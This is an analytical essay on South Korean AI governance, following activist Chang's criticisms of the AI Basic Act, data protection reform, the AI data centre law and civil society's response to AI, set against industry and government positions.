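Chang thinks the older demand for control over one's own data is now too limited, because one person's consent has little force against a company with enormous wealth and power. She proposes rights at three levels and uses call centres to explain them.

Chang argues that workers should first have the right to know when an AI system is learning from their work. Call centre workers often do not know that their conversations are used to train AI. She thinks they should also be able to opt out, and she advises unions to bargain for this right because the law does not yet provide it. She says some American unions have already won promises that employers will not use recorded calls to evaluate individual workers. She is interested in opting out because it is hard to get prior consent from every person when training on a very large scale. She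 adds that a similar proposal failed in California in 2024 after companies opposed it, while a transparency rule passed.

Chang and colleagues criticise the AI Basic Act for not requiring developers of general-purpose AI to disclose their training data. Data protection law was also moving away from her position. In June 2026 she described plans to let companies use personal data for AI without consent if the data protection commission approved, and said the Assembly had already allowed this for self-driving vehicles.

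Chang wants people assessed by algorithms to receive an explanation, and to be able to refuse the automated assessment and be assessed another way. She wants regulators or expert third parties to examine the system, rather than have companies publish source code, which may be a trade secret and which most people could not read. They would need records to do this. She cites the case of the chatbot Iruda. When the data protection commission asked its developer how many children under 14 were in its data, the company said it did not know and had not recorded the number.

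The commission penalised the company in April 2021 despite the missing record, and a note to Kim Seong-yi's interview gives the number of children as about 200,000. The case still shows why a regulator cannot rely on whatever a company happens to keep. The Act requires operators of high-impact AI to keep records, and the draft decree set the period at five years, but under the ministry's interpretation the employer or hospital has no such duty. Chang also says that EU law requires companies above a certain size to have an independent auditor, which describes the EU's rules for very large online platforms better than its AI Act.

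Some effects of AI would remain even if the data were lawful and the algorithm fully explained. Automation can make call centre workers keep pace with a machine, which Chang treats as a question of labour rights. She thinks people who know each field, such as trade unions and health specialists, have to identify such effects. She complains that officials discuss robots as a replacement for elderly care workers without asking how this affects the old people. One official told her privately that a care robot would not understand the strong dialects of elderly people in the countryside.

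The Act has no specific provisions for this third level, and Chang wants separate laws for fields such as health and employment. Her model is the EU's directive on platform work, which gives workers' representatives a collective right to information and does not limit its protection to fully automated decisions. A similar Korean law would close the loophole in which a decision no longer counts as fully automated because a manager glanced at an automated result.

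### Who should assess the effect on rights

Article 35 of the Act covers assessments of how high-impact AI affects basic rights. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Stiftung that the Act requires operators to carry out these assessments, but the Article only requires them to "make efforts" to do so. The 2025 report she co-wrote describes the duty more exactly and expresses doubt that such a weak one will be effective. The Business Software Alliance's list of provisions that the ministry can investigate also omits Article 35.

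Chang also objects to the science ministry's control of these assessments. She says it has kept the budget and staff for them to itself, given the work to its own agencies and shut out the Human Rights Commission. In her view the ministry is competent on security threats and technical safety, but its main job is to promote advanced industry. She points to the draft rules, which limited the assessment to matters such as privacy and discrimination and left out rights to health and fair work. A hospital's AI system could pass such an assessment even if it worsened care for everyone equally.

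The Human Rights Commission published its own tool for assessing AI's effect on human rights in May 2024, which Chang and colleagues say the ministry ignored. Chang says the Commission had earlier rejected the Iruda complaint because the chatbot was not human. Her institute then kept pressing the Commission to take a position on AI, which she says led to the 2022 guidelines.

Involving the Commission would not by itself make the assessments binding, because the Commission can only make recommendations. Chang's stronger argument is that an assessment works only if affected people take part and the operator has to respond to what they say. The decree could require both, whichever body ran the assessments.

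### The joint statements and AI safety

The institute also signed two joint statements, which show the signatories' shared position but not necessarily Chang's own wording. Six organisations, including Jinbonet, issued the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* on 20 May 2024. The summit followed a 2023 meeting of governments on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. The signatories welcomed the growing attention to AI's risks but complained that the organisers had not invited groups critical of the Korean government. They wanted international rules strong enough to stop companies from evading national ones. They treated safety and human rights as a single subject, named deepfakes as the only misuse, and did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI.

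The second statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025), came out on 29 December 2025 with more than a dozen signatories. It backed the Commission's eight objections to the draft decree, including the lack of protection for job applicants, patients and people seeking loans. It also dealt with the draft's safety duties for the most powerful systems, which applied to those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commission said no such system existed in Korea and wanted the threshold lowered to a tenth of that, 10²⁵.

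The Business Software Alliance and the think tank ITIF oppose any threshold of this kind. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), Kim and Omaar of ITIF argue that computing power does not reliably predict risk, an objection that applies to 10²⁵ as much as to 10²⁶. They propose that the government's AI safety institute test systems after release and publish the results. The signatories do not explain why danger should begin at the lower figure, but they reasonably object to a safety rule that covers no system in the country.

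They also opposed the exemption for defence and national security. The draft let the defence minister and the heads of the National Intelligence Service and the police decide which systems qualified. Yang recounts that during the debate on the Act, the lawmaker Lee Kun-tae complained that the exemption seemed to remove half of what the law covered. A ministry official replied, correctly, that the EU's Act also leaves out national security. But the Korean draft let agencies exempt their own systems, and the Human Rights Commission wanted the national AI committee to review those decisions.

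### Industry's objections and the ministry's defence

Industry and digital rights critics both call the definition of high-impact AI vague. A research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association said companies could not tell early in development whether the rules would apply to them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the definition covered emotion recognition or systems used to influence elections. The association wanted to remove obstacles to industry, while Chang's side wanted a longer list of high-impact uses and a ban on some uses.

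Industry groups and Chang also differ over the ministry's enforcement powers. Industry groups object that a simple complaint can start an investigation, and the Business Software Alliance wants officials to get a court's permission before they inspect a company's premises. Chang and her colleagues object that breaking the duties on high-impact AI carries no direct penalty. Both descriptions are accurate, since an investigation is easy to begin but unlikely to end in a fine. In April 2025 ruling-party lawmakers proposed suspending the regulatory duties for three years. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that the Human Rights Commission urged caution. The grace period is milder than the proposed suspension because it delays only the fines and the duties still apply.

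The sharpest factual dispute is over whether keeping records makes anyone safer. Kim and Omaar say the Act's self-assessments and documents add paperwork without real accountability, and would instead have each ministry set measurable results for its own field. The Iruda case is a reason to keep some records, because regulators need them to find out what went into a system. But Kim and Omaar are right that a company can complete every form and still sell a poor system. Kim, Omaar and Chang all want ministries to take charge of the fields they know, but Chang also wants individuals to have enforceable rights.

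Chang also disputes a claim she heard from a Google representative at a 2019 conference in Seoul, that accurate cancer diagnosis requires giving up transparency. Researchers could test the claim for a particular diagnostic tool, but she offers no such test. Even if it is true of some tools, a hospital could tell patients that it used such a tool and how much weight the doctor gave to the result.

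The ministry's vice minister, Kang Do-hyun, told MLex that Korea was balancing innovation against the protection of users and those affected, and that it made little sense to ask whether its system was closer to the American or the European one. The ministry opposed banning any type of AI because only the EU had done so and a ban could hold back industry. Chang gives more weight to the people harmed when a system is wrong. But the confusion over who is responsible for what is a defect even by the ministry's own standard, since it leaves companies uncertain and patients unprotected. Park reports that the presidential council on AI strategy has called for the Act to be amended to correct this.

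## Proposals for how AI policy should be made, 2026

Chang's objections to the AI Basic Act are part of a wider complaint about who makes AI policy in South Korea. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), the first part of her June interview, she argued that the government should treat AI policy as social policy as well as industrial policy. The science ministry now leads most AI policy. Chang wants the ministries responsible for welfare, gender equality and the environment to have a real share in decisions, along with unions and groups representing the people affected.

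Chang calls the current approach a more polished version of Korea's growth policy of the 1970s and 1980s, when the country imported advanced technology and human rights suffered as a result. The comparison is harsh for an elected government that invited public comments on its AI plan, but most of her evidence is about how little influence such consultation had.

### AI Civil Action

Chang makes this case partly on behalf of AI Civil Action, a coalition that civil society groups formed in late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect. Its full name translates as Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness. Its members include environmental, women's and digital rights organisations, but Chang does not list them. She says that groups in many fields, including some worried about deepfakes and violence against women, had been asking how to respond to AI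 while industry and government moved ahead quickly.

A similar alliance of 17 organisations had already commented jointly on the government's draft AI action plan in January 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026). It included the institute, Jinbonet under its new name, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, and women's and consumer groups.

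In June Chang said that AI Civil Action was concentrating on the AI Basic Act. It had also sent the National Assembly a late opinion on a data centre bill. Civil society groups then held a series of workshops on how AI affects rights in different fields, and the coalition called a public forum in Seoul for 6 November. The announcement, 디지털정의네트워크's *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026) ("Stop the runaway AI"), lists talks on technology and policy, followed by discussions on public interest and accountability. It says the forum would look for common tasks, which suggests that the members were still working out their joint demands. The similarly named AI Citizens' Forum, which launched on 22 October (이 2026, *AI시민포럼 공식 출범*), is a separate body concerned with monopoly and inequality.

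### Care robots and the national AI committee

According to Chang, the government's action plan proposes to put AI care robots in the homes of elderly people. Old people who can no longer manage with home care often move into nursing facilities, which cost the state more. Robots could delay that move and bring customers to the Korean robotics industry. The government did not ask whether the robots would also improve care, which Chang blames on the welfare ministry's lack of influence.

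The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), presents AI as a key means of restoring economic growth and improving people's lives. It says the drafters held about 100 meetings in three months and consulted a council of vice-ministers from across the government. Chang acknowledges that the welfare ministry submitted an opinion but complains that the consultation was a formality. She may be right, but she does not say what the ministry asked for or whether the drafters changed anything in response.

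Her next example is the National AI Strategy Committee, which drew up the plan. She says that roughly 80 per cent of its members were men, that it had very few representatives of citizens or workers, and that the gender equality ministry and the Fair Trade Commission were largely left out. She thinks the science ministry runs it almost entirely. She gives no membership list to support the figures. The action plan lists the science ministry as joint publisher, which fits her description of a close relationship but does not prove that the ministry controls the committee.

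The committee's membership matters more as its role grows. On 6 November 2026, the day set for the coalition's forum, the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said it would set a direction for every ministry to follow when writing or amending AI laws, with the AI Basic Act at the centre. He said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). Consistency would help with the confusion over responsibilities under the Act, but it could also spread the Act's emphasis on industry to fields such as health and employment, where Chang wants separate laws.

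### The data centre law

Chang's most detailed example is a special law to speed up the construction of AI data centres, which the Assembly passed on 7 May 2026. An operator can send the science minister a single application for permits that several agencies would otherwise handle. If an agency does not refuse by the deadline, its permit is treated as granted. According to Shin & Kim, the deadline is 150 days for a power grid impact assessment and 90 days for consultation on an energy plan. Outside the Seoul area, centres below a certain size need no grid assessment.

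The government argued that scattered and slow permits were holding back investment while other countries raced to build, according to Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly* (2026). Hwang Jung-a, one of the law's sponsors, told Digital Today that data centres were essential infrastructure for the country's growth.

Chang says the science committee passed the bill without consulting the committees responsible for the environment. She says AI Civil Action learned of the bill only after that stage, and that the full Assembly passed it within days. The bill's reported route from the science committee to the judiciary committee and then to the full Assembly supports her account of the committees. Her timing is less accurate, because the science committee approved the bill on 14 April, more than three weeks before the final vote. Digital Today reported at the time that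 41 civic groups wanted it scrapped. Climate and environmental groups had protested outside the Assembly as early as 30 March, according to 비즈한국's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly*. AI Civil Action was only days old then, which may explain why it reacted later than other campaigners.

The environment side also won on the bill's most disputed provision, which would have let data centres outside the Seoul area buy electricity directly from gas-fired power plants. The climate ministry objected that this was unfair to other industries. On 9 April the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told reporters that "we cannot concede on that part", as Lee reported for Digital Today. A month later, the judiciary committee had removed the provision after discussions with the climate ministry, according to Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly... Introduction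 of Approval Timeout System (Comprehensive)*.

Chang's argument is stronger on what remained in the law. According to 비즈한국, the law allows officials to collect residents' opinions but does not require them to, and it does not require the use of renewable energy. Critics at a forum on 30 April warned that agencies would let applications through, including those for fire safety consent, without proper review. In response to criticism of the deadlines, the judiciary committee required the National AI Strategy Committee, which Chang considers unrepresentative, to approve each request for combined processing. In June the science ministry began preparing detailed rules for the law, which takes effect in February 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*.

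### Robots at Hyundai and new bills in the Assembly

The fourth case began early in 2026, when Hyundai Motor Group announced plans to bring Atlas humanoid robots into its factories. Chang says that when workers raised concerns, President Lee publicly criticised their union, and the dispute became national news. She treats this as a sign that officials see consultation as an obstacle to growth. The case is weak evidence on its own, because she does not report what Lee said or what the union demanded. Lee may have objected to the union's position on robots without denying that it should have a say. The case also began with a company's decision, whereas her other three are about how the state makes policy.

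Some lawmakers have since moved closer to her position. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten others proposed an amendment to the AI Basic Act that would extend the high-impact list to AI that strongly influences job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. It would help workers whose tasks a system assigns, but it would probably not cover a robot that takes over a task. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists it among nine amendments that lawmakers filed in about six weeks. By early August, seven of the nine had gone to the science committee. Chang had objected to the same arrangement in the data centre case.

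In September, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 others proposed a separate law for what politicians call an "AI basic society". It would let people use public AI services without discrimination and demand an explanation or review of an AI decision. 김 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*, reports that the sponsors want to supplement the AI Basic Act, which is built around industry, technology and safety. Chang has criticized the Act in very similar terms. She had been wary of the industrial side of the "basic society" slogan, but this bill would give people some of the rights she says the Act lacks.

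### Using personal data without consent

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2. Just Digital Transition)* (2026), Chang objected to the plan to amend the Personal Information Protection Act to let the data protection commission approve the use of personal data for AI development without consent. She said this could amount to dismantling the core principles of data protection, and that informational self-determination was giving way to industrial promotion.

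The institute and its allies had raised the issue in January. Their press notice, *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개 및 민주적 통제 장치 마련 촉구 기자설명회* (2026), objected that the draft action plan took for granted that AI companies would get citizens' data in its original form. The 2020 amendments had at least required companies to pseudonymise it first.

In PIPC (2026), which announces a public consultation on reform, the commission argues that consent no longer works well because people face so many requests that they agree without understanding them. An AI agent that plans its own steps and calls on other services might need new consent along the way. The commission also mentions medical researchers who want to share pseudonymised data with colleagues abroad, and devices such as robots and smart glasses that were not foreseen when the old rules were written.

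Chang would accept part of this, since she has her own doubts about individual consent, but she would disagree about what should replace it. A review by the commission could catch abuses that people would miss when ticking a consent box, and the commission could impose conditions. But people could no longer refuse to let a company use their data unless the law added a right to opt out. Chang also has reason to doubt the commission, which largely accepted the government's defence in the airport face recognition case. None of the commission's four examples is about a company training a model on people's original data without asking them, which is the use that most needs justifying.

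In June Chang said the change was still under discussion. The commission set up a task force on wider reform on 30 July, took public comments until 31 August and promised a plan by the end of 2026. The commission did not mention the AI proposal in its announcement, so it is unclear whether the two will be combined or how far the proposal had advanced by December. Another bill, which 안 describes, would confirm that developers may train AI on non-personal data, but it would not settle the dispute over consent.

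### Why AI has no climate movement

Chang believes that in both AI and climate policy, powerful industries and the state set the agenda and citizens struggle to take part. Campaigners in both fields also ask for a "just transition", meaning that workers should not bear the burden of economic change alone. But she says digital justice has not become a popular movement. One reason is the belief that AI will decide the country's economic future, reflected in the government's aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. Another is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and that regulation can only spoil its benefits.

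She also thinks the harm is harder to see, and she distinguishes two kinds of AI. Generative AI creates content such as text and images, and most people know AI in this form and see it as new and convenient. Decision-making AI evaluates or classifies people, for example when a bank considers a loan or a school assesses a pupil. It can do more damage to someone's prospects, but the person may never learn that it was used.

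This happens in hiring, for example. Of the 396 companies that replied to a labour ministry survey of Korea's 500 largest by revenue, 21.7 per cent used AI tools in recruitment. *내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?* (문, 2026), an opinion article by a Green Party official, adds that the law on hiring procedures does not require employers to tell applicants they use these tools. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to join a campaign about it.

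The two kinds overlap, because an employer can also use a generative model to judge applications. Deepfakes are also generative AI, and their harm is visible enough that Chang gives them as a reason for forming the coalition. This fits her broader explanation, because people organised where they could see the damage. The data centre protests fit it too, because data centres are physical buildings with people living nearby and electricity costs.

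The institute is collecting Korean cases of harm, as the OECD is doing internationally. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3. The Dilemma of Civil Society)* (2026), Chang says civil society also depends on journalists and independent researchers to find out what companies do. But news organisations rely on the platforms they should be investigating, and research money favours industrial development. She recalls researchers who bought Facebook advertisements to test its system for bias and received warnings of legal action.

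### Using AI critically

Civil society groups often ask Chang both how to use generative AI and how to resist its effects. Women's organisations, for example, worry about deepfakes while considering whether AI tools could improve counselling for survivors of violence. Chang thinks that forcing people to accept a technology uncritically and demanding that they reject it outright are both technological determinism. Her view comes from the history of her movement, in which the networks that made surveillance easier also helped citizens organise. She wants groups to help decide how a technology is used, including in their own offices.

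The institute, Jinbonet and the cooperative Parti published a *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society* in December 2025. They produced it because activists were already using chatbots for work on their own judgement, while almost no organisation had a policy. The guide helps groups decide whether to use such tools and, if so, under what rules. CADE's *New guide outlines how civil society organisations can approach generative AI responsibly* notes that the guide does not encourage adoption.

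An organisation can follow this advice and still find the decision difficult. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, which monitors AI policy, began discussing its own rules when staff wondered whether to offer its 90,000 newsletter subscribers an audio summary made with generative AI. They surveyed their colleagues and held an internal debate. 김 (2026) reported in *‘참여연대 생성형 AI 이용 및 규제 가이드라인’(안) 내부 논의 사례* that they were still looking for an answer in April 2026.
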